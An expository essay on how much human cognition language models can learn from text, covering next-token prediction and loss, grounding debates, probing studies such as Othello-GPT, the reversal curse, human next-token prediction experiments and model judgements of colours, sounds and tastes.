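# How much of human cognition can be learned from text by language models?

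## What it means to learn thinking from text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Its developers give it a vast collection of human writing, have it guess each next word, and adjust it to improve its guesses. The programs behind ChatGPT and Claude were first trained this way. They can now summarise a long contract, write verse in a given style and explain why a friend might have taken offence at a remark. People long assumed that such work needed a mind, most likely one that had grown up in a body. How much of human thought a system can learn from text alone is now a practical question for cognitive science.

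Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never give sensible answers to whatever people said to it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation by text. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) recalls both in *Language and Thought*, and adds that researchers might have expected a next-word predictor to pick up some grammar and stay roughly on topic. Its ability to also make jokes and reason about unfamiliar situations shocked people inside AI as well as outside it. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, explains the low expectations in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* by pointing out that animals evolved intelligence without language, that writing is only about 5,500 years old, and that much of what an intelligent creature does involves no words.

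Fluent output has not ended the argument, since a good imitation would be fluent too. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this point in 2020 with a story about an octopus, retold in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but it fails when the other islander asks for help against a bear, because it has never had any contact with the things the words stand for. It lacks grounding, a link between a word and a thing that does not run only through other words.

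Others reply that people lack such links for many of their own concepts, since nobody perceives a prime number or a quark. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text does record. Mandelkern and Linzen add that a person who has never seen the Andromeda galaxy can refer to it by belonging to a community that uses the name, and that a model may inherit reference in a similar way. About half of the language-processing researchers who responded to a 2022 survey, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

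### Prediction, one word at a time

A model processing the sentence "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rothschild puts the usual rate at one to three tokens per word, but this example treats every word as one token. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With invented numbers, it might give "dog" one chance in 32 after "The hiker found the". After "dog", it predicts that the sentence will end or continue with something like "near the river", so it might give "was" only one chance in 256. After "was", it might give "a" one chance in eight.

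The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In bits, the three words above have surprisals of 5, 8 and 3. Loss is the average surprisal over all the tokens in a text:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the token at position i. For these three words it comes to about 5.3 bits per token, or 3.7 nats if one uses natural logarithms. Lower is better.

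After each batch of guesses, the training procedure slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. A large model has billions of them, and each moves in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this over a corpus that runs to trillions of tokens for current models. Nobody labels the hiker as a person or the dog as an animal. If such facts end up in the parameters, it is because they help with prediction.

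After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples, on human ratings of its answers, or on tasks whose results a computer can check. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 in these two steps, with pretraining to acquire language capabilities and then "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. The distinction matters here because a skill the model learned from rewards is not one it learned by predicting what people wrote.

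### What the word "cognition" covers

Cognition covers several abilities, so the question has no single answer. One is perception, where the limits of text are clearest. Ng's examples are the taste of food and the touch of a loved one. Cognition also includes concepts, such as knowing that a robin is a bird, and reasoning, which draws new conclusions from information one already has. Understanding other people involves working out what they believe and want. Bodily skill includes knowing how to knock a fruit off a high tree, which differs from being able to describe it.

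Memory is harder to classify because a language model on its own has some kinds of memory but lacks another. Its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, serves as a kind of working memory, and its parameters store long-term knowledge. Only further training can change the parameters, so a model can store a library's worth of facts and still be unable to form new lasting memories between training runs, as healthy adults do all day without effort.

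### Three senses of "capture"

A claim that a model captures some part of human thought can mean that it behaves as people do, that its internal representations are arranged like theirs, or that it computes in the same way. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about language models, so an example can help show how the three differ.

In a standard test of social understanding, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is away, and the person being tested must say where he will look for it. A model that says "the blue one" answers as people do, but the test and its answer may have been in its training data. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the story. If the probe can recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is,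 separately from where it really is, the model represents the difference between his belief and reality. The model may not use that representation to answer, so researchers alter the encoded belief and check whether the answer changes. Van Duijn and colleagues regard such interventions as the strongest evidence for a cognitive claim, and report that they are scarce. Even a successful intervention explains only how the model reaches its answer, so researchers would also need to know how people reach theirs before concluding that the two computations are the same.

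*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) separates "human-level" performance, which means equal or better scores, from "human-like" performance, which means similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population. A system can be human-level without being human-like. It can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. A child may fail Maxi's test because she misreads the question, and a model that has only been pretrained may be unable to answer in the required format while still assigning the highest probability to the right completion. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what shows on a given occasion, which helps avoid underestimating both children and machines.

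The sentence about the hiker is a good example of model behaviour matching human behaviour only up to a point. Most readers first assume that the hiker came across a dog, and have to start again when they reach "was". In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people reading difficult sentences of this and other kinds, and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. Surprisal largely accounted for the extra time readers spent on the critical word when they kept moving forward, but not when they jumped back to reread. According to *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, published by NSF, a US agency that helped fund the work, people spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part of the sentence, while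 the largest model prediction was 29 milliseconds. A researcher who had measured only forward reading might have concluded that people handle these sentences by prediction alone.

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) challenges this result. It argues that some neural models do explain the slowdown at such words through surprisal, whereas earlier studies found that the predicted effect was only a tenth to a thirtieth of the real one. If so, prediction may account for more of the difficulty than ordinary models suggest. But the existence of a suitable model doesn't show that readers work the same way, and the failure on rereading held across all 409 estimates that Timkey and colleagues tried.

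Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained on more than ten million decisions by participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices well, and its makers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that Centaur was trained to match human choices, so we should expect it to match them whatever its internal mechanism. They also obtained a comparable fit on one of the tasks from other language models that were given a description of the task but not trained on it. They call inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level behaviour the "ascription fallacy".

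The same paper extends the warning to brain recordings. A model's representations can resemble a person's brain activity because both were given the same task and wording, even if they compute differently. The resemblance is also patchy. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a brain-imaging study suggesting that models and people organise sentence meaning quite differently when it depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

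Similarities between the representations in models and brains still have some value. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of using language models to study people, discusses a thought experiment by one of those critics, Resnik, in which aliens learn to produce language by reading everything ever written and scientists can probe their brains. The reply points out that artificial vision networks have striking parallels with the visual system, and that quite different architectures can converge on similar representations, which then make good hypotheses about the brain. Those hypotheses still need to be tested on people. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes observers who skip such testing and conclude that people think like language models because the models write like people.

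### Four questions inside the large one

Whether a language model can learn some part of human thought depends first on whether the information is in the text. Writing is unusually dense; Rothschild compares thirty seconds of poor-quality video, at about 2.5 megabytes, with the whole of *War and Peace*, at about 3 megabytes. Language omits most of a scene and keeps what people care about, and he thinks this is why general reasoning became computationally feasible for machines that use language. The omissions may matter more for recognising a face than for following a plot.

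Even when a text contains some information, a model trained to predict that text may not learn it in a usable form. Models that learn "A is B" in training often cannot produce "B is A". For example, a model that can name a celebrity's parent often cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. Models have no difficulty with the reversal when the facts are in the context window, as van Duijn and colleagues note, so the gap comes from how training stored the facts.

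The remaining two questions are about quantity. The first is whether a model has enough room to store what it extracts from text. People compare its parameters with the brain's synapses, which are connections between neurons that change in strength with learning. The second is whether the model has enough text to learn from. People compare the trillions of words in a training corpus with the far smaller number that a child hears. A larger model would address a shortage of room, and more writing would address a shortage of text, but neither would help with a skill that people never wrote down.

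### Why the best models are poor witnesses

A strong system's scores don't show how much can be learned from text if other kinds of training contributed to them. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims leading results in science and professional work and a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so the scores cannot be attributed to text prediction alone.

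Some recent language models are trained on more than text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a template under the European Union's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI used part of the audio and video as transcripts and captions, which are text. The summary also lists synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models and examples of real office work that OpenAI created with experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no audio or video, but it does report more than a billion images, along with prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. The summaries do not show that the images were necessary, and when one of these models solves a problem, an outsider cannot tell which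 kind of data was responsible.

Sometimes a system's success comes from the software around the model rather than from the model itself. Developers now wrap models in software that stores notes, calls other programs and checks results. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi but played reasonably well once such software added explicit steps for reasoning and verification.

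Text-only models give cleaner evidence, especially before post-training. So do pairs of closely related models in which only one was trained on images and both take the same purely verbal test. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three such pairs with recordings of 52 adults reading science articles in a brain scanner. Image training made practically no difference to how well the models predicted activity across the whole cortex. In two pairs, it improved predictions of when readers would look back, and it gave an advantage in predicting brain activity that grew as sentences became more visually evocative. The third pair showed neither effect.

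Other pairs of models also suggest that image training has a limited benefit. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) found that versions of Llama with image training rated the concreteness of words more like people do than versions without it, most clearly for concrete words. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) concludes that images help a model apply its knowledge of categories without changing that knowledge much. The models in a pair can differ in more than image training, though. In the two pairs that showed an effect in the study by Wu and colleagues, the image-trained model had also gone through an additional round of pretraining, which could explain some of the difference.

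Other evidence comes from models that learn from about as many words as a child hears, so they lack the advantage of reading more than anyone could in a lifetime. These models, like most of the matched pairs, are small by current standards, which makes their successes more informative than their failures. If a small text-only model masters a skill, text was sufficient for it. A failure doesn't show that the text lacked the necessary information, because the cause may be the model's size, the amount of text or the way it learned.

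## Why predicting text could require modelling the thought behind it

Pretraining adjusts a model only to lower its loss. Whether this could teach the model anything about thinking depends on where the loss comes from.

### Two sources of surprise

Let P(x) be the probability that people write a text x, and Q(x) the probability that a model assigns to it. Averaged over the texts that people actually write, the model's loss has two parts:

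E[−log Q(x)] = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

This follows from writing −log Q(x) as −log P(x) + log(P(x)/Q(x)) and averaging over P. Averaging −log P(x) gives H(P), the entropy of the text, which is the surprise that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Averaging log(P(x)/Q(x)) gives D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise caused by errors in the model's probabilities. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The same split holds for each token, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. H(P) depends on how people write, which training does not change, so training can lower the loss only by shrinking the divergence.

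A writer's reasoning leaves regularities in the text, and a model that captures one of them predicts the text better on average than an otherwise identical model that misses it. Suppose a page reads "3,467 × 8,291 = 28,744,897" and each digit is one token. A model that has learned only that the answer has eight digits must guess them, with a total surprisal of about 26 bits. The last digit has to be 7, because 7 × 1 = 7, and learning this rule reduces the surprisal by 3.3 bits. Rounding the factors to 3,500 and 8,300 makes 2 the likely first digit, which removes almost as much. The middle digits depend on carries throughout the calculation. Unless the model has memorised this product, it can predict them reliably only by doing something equivalent to multiplication. If the writer used a calculator, the factors fully determine the answer, so better prediction could remove all 26 bits.

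However, this saving lowers the average loss only in proportion to how often such text occurs. If one product like this appears in every million tokens, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by less than 0.00003 bits per token. A model can therefore have a very low loss without being able to multiply.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagined a model predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel, as the detective announces it. If the model guesses evenly among six suspects, its surprisal is about 2.6 bits. If it uses the clues to give the right name a probability of 90 per cent, the surprisal falls to 0.15 bits. Sutskever concluded that a network which learns the statistics of text well enough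 learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", including people's hopes and motives. He called better next-word prediction perhaps the most important difference between GPT-4 and the earlier ChatGPT.

He also described an experiment at OpenAI that predated the company's first GPT model. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in unlabelled Amazon reviews, and found a single unit in it that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. A reviewer's opinion affects which words come next, so tracking it helps with prediction.

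The detective story also shows the weak point in the argument. A model could favour the least suspicious character because the culprit in such stories is often that character, or because it had read a plot summary elsewhere. Either would lower the loss without any weighing of clues. The formula measures only how good the prediction is, regardless of how the model reaches it. It also describes the best possible predictor, while training produces whatever predictor the procedure happens to find. Sutskever acknowledged the gap in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), where he said that understanding in a network is hard to define but prediction error is easy to measure and reduce, so developers work on prediction error instead. He expected the result to resemble human speech because he also assumed that artificial neurons are not so different from biological ones.

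A theorem in Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, makes part of the argument precise. They suppose that hidden concepts c, such as a topic or a sentiment, generate both the context x and the next token y, so that

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts. A good predictor then has to work out, at least implicitly, which concepts probably lie behind what it has read. They prove that the model's internal representation of the context is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of these probabilities, which would explain why simple linear probes can often recover concepts from a model. The proof assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model and successful training. It also assumes that the text almost determines the concepts, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker's intent or tone may never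 show in the words.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that nothing in the task of predicting human writing limits a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer can choose 89 and 97 first and multiply them. A model predicting the text from left to right has to factor 8,633, which is much harder, and with large enough primes no known method would do it in a reasonable time. Similarly, the researchers who wrote the results section of a scientific paper only had to run the experiment and report what happened, but the model has to predict the results.

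Another of his examples is human error. Forgetting to carry a digit takes a person no effort, but to predict the mistake, a model has to work out both the right answer and which errors this kind of writer tends to make. The model also has much less time, because it computes each token in a fixed number of steps, one for each of its layers, while a person may spend days on a paragraph.

Yudkowsky infers that models are unlikely to think as people do, since they learn a different and harder task. One reader of the post pointed out that its title is about trained models, while the argument is only about the task that trains them. Another disputed the comparison with "being an actual human", because almost any task, including those people face, can be done better than people do it. In the discussion Yudkowsky fell back on the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to do the prediction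 task perfectly. That is hard to dispute, and it means that improving beyond human level can still lower the loss.

Sutskever was more hopeful on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said that if a model has learned how people's thoughts and feelings lead to their behaviour, one could ask it what a person of exceptional insight would do, and it might be able to extrapolate an answer even if no such person has ever existed.

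### What a sequence predictor learned about a board game

Checking whether a model has captured the cause of a text is difficult when the cause is a person's thinking, but easier with a board game, where the hidden state is known exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The model was not given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million computer-generated games, it predicted an illegal move as the most likely next one only about 0.01 per cent of the time.

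The model could have predicted moves using a large collection of rules of thumb about which moves follow which. To find out whether it also tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, but probes with one extra layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc, let the model finish its computation, and looked at its next move. The predictions changed to suit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. So the model was using the information about the board in its activations to choose its moves.

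Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that linear probes worked well after all if they classified pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white. The model's representation was simple, but not in the terms the first researchers had expected. A model could likewise represent psychological concepts in unexpected terms, and nobody has a full list of the alternatives to try.

Othello is a favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a paragraph rarely determines what its writer was thinking. The computer-generated games also involved no strategy, so although the model learned the state of the board, there was no player's reasoning for it to learn.

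In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicted well, apparently without learning the law behind its data. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated orbits of planets, and it became very good at predicting a planet's next position. Newton's law of gravitation generates these orbits, so they tested whether the model had learned anything like it. They trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program that searches for a simple formula to describe its predictions. A model that had relied on Newton's law should have needed little new training to predict the forces correctly. Instead, the formulas made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

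Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so good prediction doesn't require knowing the underlying law. The model trained on orbits probably found regularities that were good enough to continue an orbit but of little use for anything else. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that a predictor can learn to represent the hidden state behind its data, but the orbit results show that accurate prediction alone is poor evidence that it has done so.

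### How well people predict text

People are worse than language models at predicting text, which suggests that low loss is not the same thing as human-like thought. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured this with a game. Sixty people worked through passages of web text, guessing each token and then seeing the correct one. They made 18,530 guesses in total and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only about 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

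Some of the gap came from tokens that split words in unfamiliar places. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They cite an earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues that found a smaller gap on a podcast transcript, with 28 per cent for people and 36 per cent for GPT-2.

Counting correct guesses ignores how confident a player was in the alternatives, which the loss takes into account. But nobody can give a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed a second game for 54 players. Each round showed a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters. The player chose one of eleven values, from 1 to 99 per cent, for how likely the first token was to be the real one. This gives the ratio between the probabilities that the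 player assigns to the two tokens. All the probabilities must add up to one, so enough ratios allow an estimate of the probability of the real token:

h(y | c) = 1 / Σ [h(x | c) / h(y | c)]

Here h is the player's probability, c is the passage, y is the real token, and the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of likely tokens.

People did worse than GPT-2-small on this measure too. The result is rough, because the test used only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at giving calibrated probabilities. Still, it is more direct than the older estimate that put people ahead of GPT-3. That estimate came from asking people how human sentences sounded, fitting a curve to the answers for weak models, and extending the curve to much stronger ones.

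These people could all write more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to assign probabilities to every plausible one. A sports report might name any of several hundred players next, and knowing how often each name appears in print lowers a predictor's loss without improving its reasoning. Much of a good language model's advantage over people at this game may come from knowledge of this sort.

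Even where people and models predict text equally well, they may do so in different ways. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages from spoken stories, one word at a time, and occasionally asked for the next word. Each passage then repeated without a break. For one passage, the word-by-word correlation between people's accuracy and GPT-2's was 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People remembered a little more each time, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect as soon as the text repeated.

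The researchers traced the difference to attention heads, parts of the network that look up earlier words. Several heads found the previous occurrence of the current word and copied whatever had followed it. The researchers then made the heads in one layer favour recent words, with a preference that faded with distance much as human memory does. This brought the model's answers closer to people's, even on passages not used for tuning. People cannot recall the last page perfectly, but training does not remove this ability from a model because it reduces prediction error. Vaidya and colleagues also cite Oh and Schuler's finding that, as language models become larger and more powerful, their surprisal predicts less accurately how long people spend reading each word.

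### Thinking that people leave out of their writing

A published proof usually omits the failed attempts, and a restaurant review seldom explains how the reviewer decided what to mention. A model therefore has to predict the next sentence without seeing the steps that led the writer to it. In principle it can infer some of those steps, as the formula from Liu and colleagues describes. But many different trains of thought can produce the same sentence, and however well a model predicts the text, it will not learn which one the writer followed.

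Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, assumed that web text is the compressed result of a much longer thought process and tried to restore the missing steps. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind passages of mathematical text. They then continued pretraining a language model of about a billion parameters on the passages together with the generated background and reasoning. The model solved 25.4 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 5.7 per cent when it was trained on the same amount of raw text.

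GPT-4o mini was far more capable than the model it was helping and had been through post-training, so some of the improvement could have come from its knowledge. A second experiment removed GPT-4o mini. The small model wrote several possible thoughts for each passage, the procedure favoured those that best explained the text, and the model trained on them before repeating the process. It kept improving for at least three rounds and did much better than models trained on the raw text.

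This is good evidence that ordinary text contains more usable information about reasoning than standard pretraining extracts. It is weaker evidence about human thought, because the procedure favours thoughts that make the text easier to predict, and these may not be the ones the writer had.

Sutskever later became more cautious about what pretraining achieves. In *Ilya Sutskever*, his second interview with Patel, he still described pretraining data as the world "as projected by people onto text", but said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

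### Failures that prediction may explain

People often think in a different order from the one in which they write. A crime novelist may choose the murderer before writing page one, although the name appears on the last page. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how this difference in order can prevent a model from ever learning to predict the important token. This is separate from the more familiar problem that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a one per cent chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer has about an 87 per cent chance of containing a mistake, but the model might still predict each token well, and software that checked its work could correct the mistakes.

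Their test is a map with several roads leading out from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and must give the route. Someone solving this on paper would start at the goal and trace the road back. During training, though, the model is given all the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, so it can find every step after the first by looking up which place is connected to the previous one. Only the first step requires planning, and once the model has learned this shortcut, it can learn to plan only from that single token.

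With 200,000 training examples, the models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they chose the right road about as often as they would have by guessing. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, a different type of network. When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model gave the goal first and worked backwards, even models trained from scratch learned the task. Training the model to predict the whole route without seeing any of the correct steps also worked on some of the easier maps, so the data already contained the information the models needed. Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering could in principle avoid the problem by tracing the road backwards first, if their training has taught them to do so.

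The order in which a text states a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) called models' difficulty in reversing "A is B" the "reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. They then trained models on facts about invented people, so that neither direction was already in the data. When the question was reversed, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Training a model to predict B after A changes how it responds to A, but may not change how it responds to B. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, which suggests that it comes from the direction of prediction and not from a lack of information. A person who learns that Mary is Tom's mother can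 work out that Tom is Mary's child without seeing the sentence reversed.

Language models also do worse when the correct answer is something people would rarely write. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It was right 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps are the same. When a model is unsure of a letter, choosing the more common word helps it predict how a text continues, but can make it break the rule it was asked to follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that rarity cannot fully explain such failures, since their models failed on the kind of problem they had been trained on. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1, an OpenAI model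 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It did much better than its predecessors, but was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time but often failed to recognise or produce examples. One model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme. People who can explain a concept that well can generally use it too, so examiners can usually trust a student's definition. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference is unsafe for models, because their misunderstandings may differ from ours.

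The link with next-token prediction is less certain here than for the reversal curse. Definitions are common in print and applications to new cases are rarer, so a predictor could easily learn definitions without learning to apply them, but the study did not train models to test this explanation. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, made errors of this kind even though it had been trained to reason at length before answering.

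## What text conveys about the senses and the body

A long-standing objection to text-only models is that all their knowledge is about words. They learn which words go with "sour" and "heavy", but they have never tasted or lifted anything. Similarly, a model that defines a rhyme scheme correctly but then fails to use it seems to have learned how people describe poetry, but not how to write it.

### Why words may not be enough

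In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people reading its output. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his illustration of this "symbol grounding problem", in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters that the learner cannot read. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains Harnad's conclusion that some symbols must get their meanings from a connection to the world, because they cannot all get them from other symbols. People can then learn many other meanings through language. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight needs only the phrase "a striped horse" to learn what a zebra is.

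Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and he hoped that combining them with neural networks would solve the problem. Language models are neural networks, but a text-only model still receives only words, so he and others have applied the argument to these models too. In *Language writ large* (2025), he argues that models such as ChatGPT have none of the sensory and bodily connections that let people link words to things. He suggests that some of their apparent understanding may come from constraints built into human language that show up at large scale.

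Bender and Koller's octopus, which taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate one of the people talking through it, is in much the same position as the learner with the dictionary. Their argument assumes that a model trained on text receives only the form of language (sequences of words), that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to, and that no amount of word patterns can reveal what that is. If all three assumptions are true, a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, and the failure should show up in a sufficiently sensitive test. For example, the octopus may use the word "coconut" perfectly in conversation, but knowing which words usually appear near "coconut" will not help it pick out a coconut from a pile of objects.

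### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which doesn't refer to any object, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to something that doesn't exist. Even a word for an ordinary object can apply to things unlike any that people have seen. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an entry in an online system. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment.

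According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. On this view, a model that predicts that people put stamps on letters has already learned part of what a stamp is. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and absent for others. They also accept that a system with a body and senses like ours might end up with the most human-like understanding.

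One answer to the coconut test is that people's concepts also have gaps. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, nobody could have identified it by its composition, yet the word already meant something. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it may know that coconuts grow on palms and that people crack them open to eat. So the disagreement is partly about whether a missing link to the world makes a concept incomplete or empty. Harnad's dictionary example is persuasive because the learner seems to have learned nothing at all. But that learner has only definitions, while a language model has trillions of words in which people argue, explain and plan.

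Piantadosi and Hill explain that a model could recover these relations because human concepts generated the text. They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes them. The comparison has become less reassuring since 2022, because the model that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated planets predicted orbits very well without learning Newton's law. Researchers therefore need to test whether a language model recovers the relations between human concepts, and the senses are a good place to do so because the case against learning from text is strongest there.

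### Turning judgements into a map

Researchers can't compare two people's experiences of red directly, but they can compare which colours each person finds similar. Suppose people rate similarity from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and give red and orange 0.7, orange and blue 0.3, and red and blue 0.1. Subtracting each rating from 1 gives distances of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The colours can then be drawn as the corners of a triangle with sides of these lengths, where red and orange are close together and blue is far from both.

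If a language model gives the same pairs 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, its triangle has sides of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, a slightly different shape. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. Three pairs are too few for this correlation to mean much, but 14 colours give 91 pairs. With that many, a procedure called multidimensional scaling searches for positions whose distances fit the ratings as closely as possible, producing a map of how the colours relate.

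A map of how similar colours look to people is roughly a circle, because violet and red look fairly similar despite being at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. A model given only the wavelengths would have no basis for arranging colours in a circle. But even an accurate map doesn't fully capture what colours look like to a person, because two people whose colour experiences differed throughout would produce exactly the same map if the distances between colours were the same for both.

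Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of this kind with colour words in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* Piantadosi and Hill report that a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space. Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match was unlikely because people use colour words for much more than naming colours, as in "green with envy".

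The octopus gets stuck because a map of relations alone doesn't show which point corresponds to which thing in the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that language models could match their own structure to the real one after being given only a few examples of how words connect to things. If this holds more generally, seeing a few of the objects it has heard about might be enough to help the octopus work out the rest.

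### Colours, sounds and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, spoken consonants, tastes and instrument timbres. The models received a written description of each pair, such as web colour codes, and three examples of human ratings to show the format. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with human judgements.

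The reported correlations between model and human ratings are about 0.9 for pitch, loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The lower figures are better than they look, because people don't always agree with each other either. Two halves of the human ratings correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. GPT-4 matched people about as well as could be expected on both.

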